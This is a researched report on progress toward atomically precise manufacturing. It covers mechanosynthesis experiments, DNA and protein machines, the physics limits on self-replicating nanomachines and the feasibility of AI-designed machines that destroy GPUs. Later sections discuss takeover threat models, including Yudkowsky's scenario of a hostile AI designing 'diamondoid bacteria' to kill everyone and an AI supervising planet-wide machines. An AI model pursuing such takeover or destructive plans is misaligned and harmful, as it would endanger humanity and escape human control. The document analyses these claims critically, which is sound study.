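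They then redesigned the tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the two-carbon end more tightly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule could attach in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, or −196 °C. Laboratories can reach the higher temperature with liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper and easier to handle than liquid helium. The company has reported adding carbon only at 4 kelvin.

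The researchers used this tool to remove about ten silicon atoms, one after another, to cut an L-shaped pit. In another case, an operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface. They saw it in the image and removed it with a further operation, a simple form of error correction.

When researchers removed two atoms from neighbouring rows of a silicon surface, the atoms around the gaps sometimes moved and paired up in a new position. In one experiment, several pairs seem to have rearranged while the microscope was scanning them. Sceptics had worried that atoms on an exposed diamond surface would shift in this way during construction. Silicon has weaker bonds than diamond, but these results show that an atom put in the right place may not stay there. Anyone planning a build would need to know how the surface will settle after every step.

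### What the experiments settle in the old argument

CBN Nano's tool does the kind of chemistry that Smalley thought "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" would make impossible. It reaches a chosen site without needing a finger for every nearby atom, and it releases its carbon there. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, the most detailed outside assessment so far, concludes that both difficulties were "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions" in these limited systems. Biostasis is a cryonics publication, and cryonicists hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen patients, so it is not neutral, but the evidence supports its conclusion here. The tool did stick to bare silicon, and the researchers gained control over what it stuck to by changing its structure.

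The experiments also take place in a vacuum, which counters Smalley's suggestion that such precise chemistry needs water. His complaint that few reactions are dependable still mostly holds, since CBN Nano has added only a few, all on silicon. Nobody has yet used this method to build up a diamond surface or make a solid, three-dimensional object.

Jones's objections were about machines with moving parts, and these structures have none. Even Snodin's core APM, the least demanding version of the idea, requires nanoscale machines to do the assembling. In Ottawa, the part that touches the work is a molecule, but a microscope of ordinary laboratory size positions it. Each molecule can be used only once, and chemists make new ones by conventional methods. Nothing the microscope has built could help make another tool or another microscope.

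Outside reaction has been sparse. Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, covered the work for the hobbyist engineering site Hackaday. Programmers and engineers discussed it on Hacker News in a thread started by gene-h (2026), *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon*. One commenter called it impressive but pure research, with any practical use more than a decade away. A user posting as "jeremybarton", the name of one of the paper's co-authors, thought the basic scientific question was now closed and the next problem was scale, which would need "LOTS of manipulators."

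Years before these results, Moriarty expressed the same doubt in an interview quoted by IEEE Spectrum. He said he did not believe anyone could scale the technique up to make large objects from arbitrary materials, and nothing in the new papers contradicts him.

Biostasis lists independent replication among what is still missing. In 2023, Bothra and colleagues, a different group, reported a related result. They used a carbon-based molecule to transfer single gold atoms, but did not build with carbon. Repeating CBN Nano's work would require custom microscopes and specially made molecules. The company has also filed patents and treats its underlying data as intellectual property, although Blue and colleagues say they will consider reasonable requests from academics. It has sent the 2025 papers to journals for review, according to a conference abstract by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, *Mechanosynthetic,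 atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*.

### How far this is from a nanofactory

The gap is easiest to see in numbers. The right-hand column uses Drexler's targets and the one-kilogram example worked out from them earlier.

| | CBN Nano's results | A nanofactory |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 3 to 16 in 100 carbon transfers | about 1 in 10^15 operations |
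| Speed | probably minutes per operation | over 10^6 operations per second in each device |
| Temperature | 4 K, or 77 K for removing silicon | about 300 K |
| Largest product | 18 placed carbon atoms | about 5 × 10^25 atoms in a kilogram of carbon |
| Devices working at once | 1 | about 5 × 10^15 |

Small error rates compound quickly. If each step succeeds 93 percent of the time and nobody corrects the failures, the chance of getting through 100 steps is

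0.93^100 ≈ 0.0007,

or about 0.07 percent. An even chance of finishing 100 steps would take a success rate of 99.3 percent. For a million steps, the rate of failure would have to fall below about one in 1.4 million.

If every failure left the site unharmed, researchers could retry failed steps and complete 100 steps in only about 108 attempts. Some failures are harmless, but others damage the site. For example, a tool that removes the wrong hydrogen atom leaves a reactive gap that researchers then have to fill. In 2017, other researchers showed that a conventional probe can put single hydrogen atoms back on silicon, a technique they called "atomic white-out". CBN Nano has not yet reported an equivalent repair with its own tools.

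The perfect record for removing silicon is encouraging, but 163 successes in a row are too few to show how often very rare errors occur. A failure rate of nearly 2 percent would still produce such a run about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10^15, testers would need about 3 × 10^15 operations without a failure, which would take a single device 95 years at a million operations per second.

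The papers don't report how long each operation takes. The researchers take an image after each approach, and an STM image commonly takes minutes. Suppose one transfer of two carbon atoms takes ten minutes. A ball of diamond 10 nanometres across contains about 92,000 atoms, so one microscope working day and night would need more than ten months to build it, even if it never made a mistake. A single device in Drexler's nanofactory is supposed to work at least 600 million times faster than that.

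Automation could remove some of the delay, but it would not increase the number of microscopes. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported in September that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States had developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

Warmth would make precise work harder. In the simple spring model of thermal vibration, a part strays about nine times as far at 300 kelvin as at 4 kelvin. A reactive molecule might then touch the wrong atom more often, and finished structures might rearrange. Cowie and colleagues saw their carbon pairs survive for days to weeks, but only at 4 kelvin. Some positional control is possible at room temperature, where researchers were pushing whole molecules into place by 1996. A factory could also run cold, but cooling takes energy, and machines that left the factory would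 have to work at the temperature outside.

The number of reactions may be the most informative measure over the next few years. So far CBN Nano's tools can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, bond a carbon pair to silicon and bond one carbon pair to another. Freitas and Merkle calculated in *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008) that a self-sustaining system for building diamond would need nine kinds of tool. The three main ones remove hydrogen, add hydrogen and place carbon pairs. CBN Nano has versions of two of those three, but they work on silicon rather than diamond. The nine-tool system could also recharge its tools and make new ones, which nobody has attempted in the laboratory.

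Wang, an early investor in the company's predecessor, is more generous in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*, estimating that the published work has met 60 to 70 percent of the early requirements in a roadmap for a molecular workstation. Wang agrees that work on diamond surfaces and with several tools at once has yet to be done. According to Biostasis, conference abstracts suggest that the company's next step is to place carbon groups that include hydrogen. Such a group has two different ends, so the researchers would have to control its orientation.

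### DNA, proteins and molecular machines

The soft path has nearly the opposite strengths. In DNA origami, a method Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, many short strands of DNA fold a long strand into a designed shape by each pinning two parts of it together. The strands' sequences determine where they bind, so they can assemble through random motion. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) reports that even a very small batch yields around 10^12 copies, and that designers have made boxes, gears and rotors.

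A typical flat piece of DNA origami has about 200 points, each with a unique address, spread over 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres. Designers can attach a dye, a metal particle or an enzyme at any of them. The points are about 7 nanometres apart on average, roughly 45 times the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. The order of atoms along each DNA strand is exact, but the structure bends and wobbles in water. It works well for arranging large molecules but poorly for holding small ones still.

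Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an automated news digest, lists several advances from 2025 and 2026, including better rules for folding DNA origami quickly, a DNA engine that uses RNA as fuel to repeat a cycle of movement, and software for designing DNA structures about 2 micrometres across. Earlier structures of that size weighed about 5.4 billion daltons, which corresponds to around half a billion atoms. No scanning probe has assembled anything close to that size.

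Protein design has also advanced quickly, mainly with the help of AI. In May 2026, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published hollow protein cages that assemble themselves from one or two kinds of designed part. The designers controlled the curve of the wall, as some viruses do, to make larger cages than simple symmetry allows. The same laboratory designed small proteins that switch certain cell receptors on or off. A 2026 review in *Nature* described single machines that can bind, change shape and speed up a reaction as the field's next frontier. A protein that builds things on instruction would need at least those three abilities.

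The important test for APM is programmable positional assembly, in which a machine brings a chosen building block to a chosen place, joins it there, and does something different when given different instructions. Chemists have shown this on a small scale. In 2010, Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University made a DNA "assembly line" in which a walking DNA device passed three stations. The researchers could set each station to add a gold particle or not, so the line had eight possible products. In 2017, David Leigh's group in Manchester built a molecule with a movable arm that carried a smaller molecule between two reaction sites. They could choose which of four versions of the product it made by switching the arm at different times.

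Both machines are programmable and depend on position, but each offers only a handful of choices and makes a small product. A general-purpose builder would need to put a block at any of thousands of sites, which neither machine could do. The machines of 2025 and 2026 in Brevix's list do not close that gap. Perhaps the closest is a molecular motor from Berlin that helps thread one molecule through another during synthesis, but it makes only one kind of product. The protein cages and DNA structures are much more complex, but they assemble themselves, so designers no longer control where each part goes once they have ordered the parts.

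Recent experiments on the hard path have produced the first step-by-step carbon chemistry of the kind that diamondoid machinery would require. The soft path already has mass production, working motors and demand from large industries. Nobody has combined the two paths by using DNA or protein to hold reactive molecules as firmly as the inverted microscope does.

### Tiny diamonds without positional control

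Two recent methods for making very small diamonds are not mechanosynthesis, though they could easily be mistaken for progress in it. *Making diamonds with electron radiation* (University of Tokyo, 2025) describes how Eiichi Nakamura's team fired an electron beam at crystals of adamantane, the same cage-shaped molecule that CBN Nano uses in its tools. The beam broke bonds between carbon and hydrogen, and the cages joined up into diamond without any defects. The particles grew up to 10 nanometres across, and one microscope would need more than ten months to build a ball that size. The team did not choose where any atom went. Other hydrocarbons failed to form diamond under the beam, so the method depends on adamantane already having the right shape.

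A group led by the Max Planck Institute for Polymer Research used high pressure and heat to turn flat carbon molecules of a known size into diamond. The Max Planck Society's *Nanodiamonds by Molecular Design* (2026) gives the diamonds' size as around three to four nanometres. The researchers could also make the diamonds fluoresce by including silicon or germanium in the starting molecules.

These particles are very uniform, but they are not atomically precise in Drexler's sense, which would require every copy to have the same number of atoms in the same arrangement. A diamond sphere three nanometres across has about 2,500 atoms, and one four nanometres across has about 5,900, so two particles from the same batch could differ by thousands of atoms. The experiments do suggest that some small diamond parts might be available without mechanosynthesis, if engineers ever found a way to sort and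 join them.

### Who pays for the research

The most advanced work on the hard path is funded largely by Canadian Bank Note, a company that prints banknotes. In 2017 it acquired Nanofactory Corporation, the small private firm that CBN Nano grew out of, according to a biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) announced C$40 million for a C$220 million project. Canadian Bank Note would supply the other C$180 million, which BetaKit reported was part of the largest research investment in the company's history.

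Henderson (2019) described this as a five-year plan in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*. That works out to $44 million a year, about 2 percent of what the US government requested for all nanotechnology in 2026. The company's papers from 2025 and 2026 still credit the same federal agreement.

Canadian Bank Note is interested in the technique because it hopes to mark money and official documents with microscopic features that only a special scanner could detect, according to Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills*. CBN Nano has since emphasised electronics and quantum devices. In *A Mechanosynthesis Platform for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Durand presents the technique as a complement to existing ways of patterning silicon. Its more ambitious supporters still hope to build nanofactories. The Nanofactory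 Collaboration, a research network that set out to design one, points to a development pathway published in 2025.

Funding for the soft path is broader, but most of it is for medicine and basic biology. For example, Skape Bio launched in May 2026 to develop drugs from the Baker laboratory's designed proteins. Few funders on either path say they want APM itself. In 2015, Open Philanthropy found only a few small nonprofits working on it explicitly. One of them, the Foresight Institute, still gives grants for biotechnology and nanotechnology.

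## Self-replicating machines outside the laboratory

Disabling the world's GPUs would take more than a working nanofactory. Someone would first have to work out how to design machines for it to make that could work outdoors on every continent, with nobody to refuel or repair them.

Most writing on the subject concerns "grey goo", tiny machines that consume the living world to make more of themselves. Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, listed what grey goo would require in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). Someone would have to shrink both a nanofactory and the equipment that turns raw matter into usable ingredients until they could move about. Each machine would need a way to gather raw matter and a small, efficient control computer, and would have to be too small for people to clean up easily. Phoenix did not consider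 grey goo the main danger from nanotechnology, partly because it would serve no practical purpose, but he thought someone would probably try to make it eventually.

### Why manufacturing does not need free-living replicators

The GPU scenario could involve either free-living replicators or factory-made devices that cannot copy themselves. The 2021 conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky use the example of "self-replicating open-air nanosystems". *AGI Ruin* mentions only "nanomachines", which could be either kind.

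In "Safe exponential manufacturing" (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturers have no use for free-living replicators. According to Drexler's summary of the paper in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), "non-self-replicating systems provide a simpler and more efficient way" to do the work. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy, in *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), that a nanofactory would probably build a second nanofactory as several separate pieces that fit together. He thought it could make the parts in about 1,000 seconds with enough power and cooling.

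Arithmetic supports the argument even at Drexler's slower published target, in which a factory takes 10^4 seconds to make its own weight. If a one-kilogram factory and its copies spend ten rounds making more factories, there will be 1,024 of them after 28 hours. In one more round, or just under three hours, they could make about a tonne of small devices that could not copy themselves. All the copying would happen indoors, where people could switch the factories off.

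A device that never copies itself can also do without the miniature factory, the ingredient processor and most of the gathering system in Phoenix's list, though it still needs energy and some means of control. However, somebody has to distribute it and replace it when it breaks, which would matter if the machines had to prevent people from building new GPUs for years. Free-living replicators could maintain their own numbers, but that would also make them much harder to get rid of.

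### From one machine to a tonne

The usual argument for the power of replicators is about doubling. Start with one machine that weighs 10^-15 kilograms, about as much as a bacterium, and suppose that the population doubles every 10^4 seconds. To reach 1,000 kilograms it must grow by a factor of

1,000 ÷ 10^-15 = 10^18 ≈ 2^60,

which takes 60 doublings. The time is

60 × 10^4 = 6 × 10^5 seconds,

or about a week. There would then be 10^18 machines, enough for about 2,000 on every square metre of the Earth's surface, including the oceans.

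Almost all the growth would come at the end of the week. The whole population would weigh a milligram halfway through the week and about 2.5 kilograms a day before the end. Half of the final tonne would appear in the last three hours.

Drexler made a similar calculation in *Engines of Creation*, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes at length. He imagined a replicator of a billion atoms that adds a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion replicators, and in less than a day they would together weigh a ton. But his replicator was "floating in a bottle of chemicals", which supplied everything it needed. The 10^4-second figure is for factories, so it also assumes that someone delivers the supplies.

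By the same arithmetic, a bacterium that divided every 20 minutes would have descendants outweighing the Earth in 44 hours. Bacteria can divide that fast, but they soon run out of food or space, poison their surroundings with waste, or get eaten.

### What the doubling sum leaves out

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives four conditions for continued exponential growth. The machines need plentiful materials, energy and information, and they need room to move. They must also be able to get rid of waste, including heat, and must not break down or be destroyed too quickly.

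Lack of room can stop the doubling early. If the machines sit side by side on a flat surface like hexagonal tiles, those in the middle are soon surrounded and have nowhere to put a copy. Doubling ends after five generations. After that, only the machines at the edge can reproduce, so the population grows far more slowly, roughly with the square of time. Spreading out can postpone this, but it requires the machines to travel.

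A replicator in the wild would have to copy itself from whatever materials it found, which might contain too little of some elements it needs. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, compared the elements in published designs for diamondoid parts with those in living things and rocks. Sulphur was the scarcest relative to need. It makes up as much as 8 percent of the designs by weight but only about 0.2 percent of a human body, so collecting enough might make a machine take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. Freitas thought designers could avoid most of the other shortages by choosing different materials.

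Energy also limits replication. Using an estimate by Drexler, Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machinery would use about 100 megajoules, nearly all of which would end up as heat. Burning a kilogram of wood releases 19 megajoules, so a machine fuelled by wood would have to consume more than five times its own weight to make each copy. Building a tonne would take only about as much energy as an American home uses in electricity in two and a half years, but supplying it quickly would be harder. At one doubling every 10^4 seconds, each kilogram of machines would need 10 kilowatts and would give off about as much heat as four or five electric kettles.

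Sunlight could supply the energy for replication only slowly. Freitas calculated that a solar-powered machine two micrometres across would need roughly 3 to 15 hours of sunlight to build a copy. A smaller machine would be faster because it has more surface for its weight, but the ultraviolet light in sunlight breaks chemical bonds, and a single broken bond might be fatal to a machine that small. Freitas estimated that the smallest airborne machine able to reproduce for enough generations to fill the sky would be about 99 percent shielding by volume.

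The week also does not include travel time. A small machine cannot fly much faster than the wind, which Freitas put at about 10 metres per second on average. At that speed, it would take 23 days to reach the other side of the world. He did not consider this a firm limit, because growth could begin in many places at once.

Faulty copies would slow the growth only moderately. If half of all copies failed, the population would grow by half in each round instead of doubling, and it would reach a tonne in 12 days instead of 7. Damage to working machines is more serious, because the population dies out if the average machine breaks before making one working copy, no matter how quickly an undamaged machine could reproduce.

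The time needed to reach a tonne therefore depends heavily on the conditions outside:

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time for 60 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | Drexler's replicator in a bottle of chemicals | 17 hours |
| 10^4 seconds | Drexler's target for factories | 7 days |
| 3 to 15 hours | Freitas's estimate for a small solar-powered machine | 8 days to 5 weeks, not counting nights |
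| 4.7 days | The factory target, slowed 41-fold by lack of sulphur | about 9 months |

Every row still assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that few machines break. Nobody has built a replicator of this kind, so nobody knows how quickly one would wear out.

### How heat would reveal replicators that ate the biosphere

Freitas wrote the 2000 paper to find out how fast replicators could consume all life on Earth, a scenario he called "global ecophagy". The smallest machine he thought could do it would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, its descendants could consume the biosphere in about two hours.

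Heat would make that impossible. Freitas put the weight of all living things at about 5 × 10^15 kilograms. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, converting it would release 5 × 10^23 joules. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. With the surface 4 °C warmer, it would lose roughly an extra 10^16 watts, about 500 times as much power as humanity uses. The time required is then

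5 × 10^23 ÷ 10^16 = 5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 19 months, which Freitas rounded to 20. He chose 4 °C because he thought climate scientists would notice that much warming immediately. Faster machines would heat the planet more. If they did the job in about 12 days, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water, and their food would boil.

Freitas concluded that vigilant governments could detect every scenario he examined early enough to respond. He recommended watching the Earth's surface continuously with infrared satellites and sampling the land, sea and air. He also wanted research into defences and an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and reproduce on their own. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats his view that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop.

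The estimate depends on how much heat the machines give off. Drexler thought a very advanced system might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousand times less than the estimate assumes. Freitas accepted that such machines could complete the last doubling in about 1,000 seconds without boiling the material they consumed, but he knew of no design that could achieve this. In *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem* (2000), Peter McCluskey, who writes about future technology, doubted that all the heat would have to be released in a way that made the machines hotter and limited their spread.

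The programmer Hal Finney objected that Freitas had imagined very advanced defenders and crude attackers. In one example, the defending machines inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year, while the replicators use energy less efficiently than green plants do. Yudkowsky (2000), whom Freitas had thanked for comments on the paper, agreed. His post *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* endorsed Finney's warning that by the time anyone could build such a defence, "gray goo could have wiped out the world ten times over". Robert Bradbury (2000), another of Freitas's commenters, disagreed, replying in the same discussion that existing sensors could detect very small hot spots.

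Bradbury's reply addresses detection, but Finney's complaint was also about what would happen after detection. A satellite can find a hot spot years before anyone has a machine that can deal with it. Freitas was optimistic about the response because disabling a complex machine generally takes less energy than building one. Phoenix, however, told GiveWell that he expected attackers with nanofactories to have a large advantage over defenders.

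Freitas's paper is strong evidence that replicators could not consume the biosphere in a few days without being detected, at least with the inefficient chemistry he assumed. It is much less reassuring about machines that stop replicating early. In his main example, heat begins to limit growth when the population weighs about 5 × 10^10 kilograms, which is 50 million times the tonne in the doubling calculation. A tonne of machines scattered around the world would have no measurable effect on the climate.

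### What bacteria show

Microbes are the best evidence that free-living replicators are physically possible, and Earth has about 5 × 10^30 of them. A bacterium, for example, gathers its own food and energy, repairs some of its damage and builds a complete copy of itself without supervision.

Jones doubts that engineers could build Drexler's rigid machinery. But according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), if he had £100 million for research, he would consider how to make something like artificial bacteria, which would be similar to grey goo in some ways.

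Real bacteria are much less versatile than the replicators people fear. They grow quickly only with suitable food and at the right temperature and acidity, and none can digest everything. Freitas thought a replicator that could eat all kinds of living matter would take a long, deliberate effort to design and was very unlikely to arise by accident.

*AGI Ruin* describes machines that would not need to digest living things. Yudkowsky imagines "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. They appear in his scenario where a hostile AI kills everyone, not the one about GPUs. Freitas considered machines made almost entirely of those four elements theoretically possible but very difficult. He examined three published designs for nanoscale parts, in which the four elements made up 30 to 91 percent of the weight. Much of the rest was silicon,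 which air contains only as dust.

The people Open Philanthropy interviewed disagreed more about how likely runaway replicators are than about whether physics allows them. Drexler and Phoenix held that they are possible in principle, but expected other dangers from atomically precise manufacturing to come first. Jones and Marblestone considered a grey goo catastrophe distant and perhaps unlikely. Replicators that seek out one kind of manufactured object would be harder to build, and the interviewees were not discussing those.

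### Finding GPUs and sparing everything else

A replicator that consumes any material it can use needs to recognise only that material, but the machines in the GPU scenario would have to recognise GPUs among all the other objects in the world, damage them, and leave people and essential equipment alone. One commenter in a discussion of Yudkowsky's ideas was willing to accept "blind" grey goo as possible, but thought a version that searched for computer chips might be a completely different challenge.

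Biology gives only partial help here. Bacteria and viruses can be very selective, but they mostly recognise molecules they touch. A GPU and the chip in a pacemaker both consist largely of silicon with metal wiring. They differ in the arrangement of their tiny parts, of which a GPU has billions, so a chemical test could not reliably tell them apart. No inspection of a chip alone could reveal whether it was training an AI or processing a hospital scan.

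Because AI chips are rare, even a low error rate would destroy many other chips. Suppose the world has about 20 million AI chips and a trillion other chips. If the machines wrongly attacked one in a million of the others, they would destroy a million chips, including some in ventilators, aircraft and power stations. If they checked every chip daily for ten years, with the same chance of a mistake each time, the number would rise to about 3.6 billion.

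That sum treats the mistakes as independent, but real ones would probably come in groups. If one model of medical device contained a chip that looked like a GPU, the machines might destroy every device of that model on the same day, so hospitals could not use one as a spare for another.

The makers could reduce these errors by requiring stronger evidence before a machine attacks, but more GPUs would then survive, and even one survivor in a thousand could be too many. To miss fewer GPUs without hitting more bystanders, the machines would need to be much better at telling chips apart. That probably requires better sensors and more computing power in something the size of a bacterium, or some way for many machines to make the decision jointly.

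### Making the machines stop

Free-living replicators would also have to stop reproducing at the right time. Suppose 10^18 machines, weighing a tonne in total, receive an instruction to stop, and it fails in one out of every 10^15. About 1,000 machines would continue, and if their number kept doubling every 10^4 seconds, they would weigh a tonne again in less than six days.

Designers could give each machine a counter that limits the number of generations. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes studies from 1980 of replicators that make a fixed number of copies for a fixed number of generations and then switch to other work. But the machines would have to copy the counter too, and they could make errors. A carbon machine weighing 10^-15 kilograms has about 5 × 10^10 atoms. Even at the error rate Drexler calculated for his manipulator arm, one misplaced atom in 10^15, about one machine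 in 20,000 would contain a fault. A population of 10^18 would include 50 trillion faulty machines.

Most of those faults would do nothing or break the machine. The dangerous ones would disable the counter but leave the machine able to reproduce, so it would pass the fault to its descendants. Engineers could have each machine compare its instructions with a reference and shut down if they differed, but the checking equipment would also have to work almost perfectly.

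Freitas preferred a method called the broadcast architecture, in which the machines lack complete instructions for copying themselves and must receive them from outside, so copying stops when the broadcast ends. This is a much better safeguard than a counter, but the machines could reproduce only where the signal reached them, so they would no longer be independent. Factory-made devices need no such safeguard, because they cannot reproduce and will eventually wear out.

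The machines would also need to stop destroying GPUs if people later decided that GPUs were safe to have again. Whoever released the machines would need a stop command that worked on all of them and that nobody else could imitate. The more reliably the command worked, the more valuable it would be to anyone who wanted to build AI.

### Why Yudkowsky calls this a huge alignment problem

Yudkowsky gives these complications as his reason for not recommending the act. In the conversation with Ngo, he said it "would require way too many aligned details", because the machines would have to operate in the full open world. The AI's goals would have to include every detail its makers cared about, from bacteria the machines should avoid to equipment they should leave running.

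To design machines that spare people, the AI would also need to know a good deal about where people live, what harms them, and which systems they depend on. It might have to predict how they would respond when their computers began to melt. Yudkowsky would prefer to keep the AI away from these subjects and have it think about nanotechnology, not minds.

Engineers could test the machines in a sealed chamber with a few GPUs, a pacemaker and some living tissue, but no chamber could contain every kind of device, climate and organism that the machines would encounter outside. If the machines were simple, their makers would have to anticipate every important case. If an AI supervised them and decided the difficult cases, the makers would be trusting it with machines spread across the planet.

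Even if the machines disabled every GPU, their owner would still have a dangerous technology because, as Yudkowsky points out, such machines could probably melt other things too. Most of the difficult work, such as moving around, getting energy and avoiding people, would be the same for any target, so the owner would mainly need to change the description of what to destroy.

Drexler told Open Philanthropy that nanofactories could be protected against misuse by making them "restricted", or physically able to make only a narrow range of products. Converting a well-designed one into a weapons factory would require tools about as capable as an unrestricted nanofactory. Such restrictions could stop customers from making GPU-destroying machines, but not the organisation that builds the factories, because it would already have the unrestricted tools. Drexler thought that making sure people build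 only safe nanofactories was mainly a problem for institutions.

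## Whether advanced AI could shorten the development of nanotechnology

Yudkowsky expects an AI, not human researchers, to design the machines that would destroy GPUs. He thinks it would do so quickly enough that the slow progress of today's laboratories would be a poor guide to when the machines could exist. Critics who know the laboratory work reply that an AI would have to wait for experiments just as people do.

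### The claim in *AGI Ruin*

*AGI Ruin* makes the claim while arguing that a hostile AI could defeat humanity. In its scenario, a sufficiently capable AI designs proteins that assemble into a simple factory, which then builds more advanced machinery out of stronger materials. The final products are the "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and air. Yudkowsky calls this scenario his lower bound for what a superintelligence could do.

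Yudkowsky's route resembles Drexler's soft path, which also starts with proteins and moves on to stiffer materials, but it would be faster. Drexler imagined engineers working through several generations of machinery, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would do nearly all the work by thinking, with very little trial and error.

The GPU scenario also depends on speed. An AI that worked openly for its developers would not need to trick anyone into helping it, but it would have to finish before rival developers caught up. Yudkowsky expects five rivals to catch up within about two years, so machines that took ten years to develop would arrive too late to stop them.

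### What AlphaFold settled

Yudkowsky says critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without planet-sized supercomputers. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins with high accuracy, using ordinary data-centre hardware. Yudkowsky says the objection is less common now.

The critics assumed that a computer would need to simulate the protein's movements as it folded. AlphaFold instead learned patterns from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's general point that a seemingly hopeless calculation may have a shortcut.

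But experimenters had spent about fifty years collecting those protein structures. Nobody has a comparable collection for the reactions that would build diamondoid machinery, since CBN Nano's tools have carried out only a few kinds. Besides a protein's shape, the designer of a molecular machine must predict how the protein moves, what else it sticks to, and whether it still works beside thousands of other parts.

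### Learning more from less data

Yudkowsky also argues that a superior mind would need much less evidence than people do. His 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker in code, one bit per second. After about seven weeks, the people have 4,194,304 bits, which form a single picture. Another picture follows every ten years, and after a few, the people have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Eventually they design proteins for the senders' laboratories to make, and the proteins assemble into nanomachines. The exchange lasts three days for the senders but gives the people half a billion years to think.

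The story illustrates the theoretical limit that one bit of evidence can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits could in principle single out one possibility in about a million. People fall far short of this limit. Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, at least as a hypothesis, by the third frame.

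*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, an essay by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, calls this claim wrong or at least misleading. The dispute matters little for nanotechnology, because an AI can look up general relativity. The laws that govern ordinary chemistry are also well known, so the difficulty is in applying them.

Yudkowsky makes two qualifications that matter more here. His limit assumes infinite computing power, which no AI will have. He also points out that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, so a thousand papers about proteins may reveal very little about how a particular diamond surface behaves. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that developing self-replicating nanobots would take focused physical research, which today would have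 to involve leading human-run laboratories.

### How Yudkowsky and Soares put it now

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the subject in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and rely more on biology than *AGI Ruin* did. Algae are solar-powered factories about a micrometre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Ribosomes make only proteins, but some of those proteins build harder things, such as bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares think it "almost certainly possible" for genes to produce tiny devices that manipulate individual atoms.

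Jones's view that evolution has already adapted life closely to the nanoscale would leave engineers little room to improve on it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that evolution cannot reach many good designs. Suppose an improvement requires five genes, each carried by a tenth of the population. Only one organism in

10^5 = 100,000

will have all five, so natural selection has almost no chance to favour the combination. A molecular arm that is useless until it is complete is just the kind of device evolution would miss and an engineer might find.

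This is a good reason to expect that molecular machines better than those in living things are possible, but it isn't evidence about how long they would take to find. Bone is also weaker evidence than it seems, because cells create the conditions for its crystals to grow rather than positioning each atom.

Yudkowsky and Soares say their best guess is that developing nanotechnology is "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that testing would not take very long. They add that their book does not depend on this guess, and its story of an AI takeover does not involve atomically precise manufacturing. The GPU scenario relies more heavily on that technology.

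### titotal's investigation

The most detailed criticism is titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). Yudkowsky appears to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria". The earliest use titotal could find was a tweet from September 2021, and a Google Scholar search found no matches. The closest real research was on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which the Nanofactory Collaboration of Freitas and Merkle pursued from the early 2000s. Its members had hoped to reach mass parallel assembly by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030.

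As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the collaboration's list was theoretical. Only one experimental team had joined, led by Moriarty at Nottingham. Moriarty told titotal that the team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images. When the end of a microscope's probe loses its shape on silicon, researchers can often repair it by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the probe to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Preparing a good diamond surface was also difficult. The team gave up on diamond and switched to silicon.

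titotal sees this as an example of how practical obstacles can defeat a plan that seems sound in theory. The theorists had carefully compared tools for placing carbon on diamond, but experimenters could not see the surface well enough through their microscopes to know whether a tool had worked. Someone who had never used such a microscope would probably not have predicted this.

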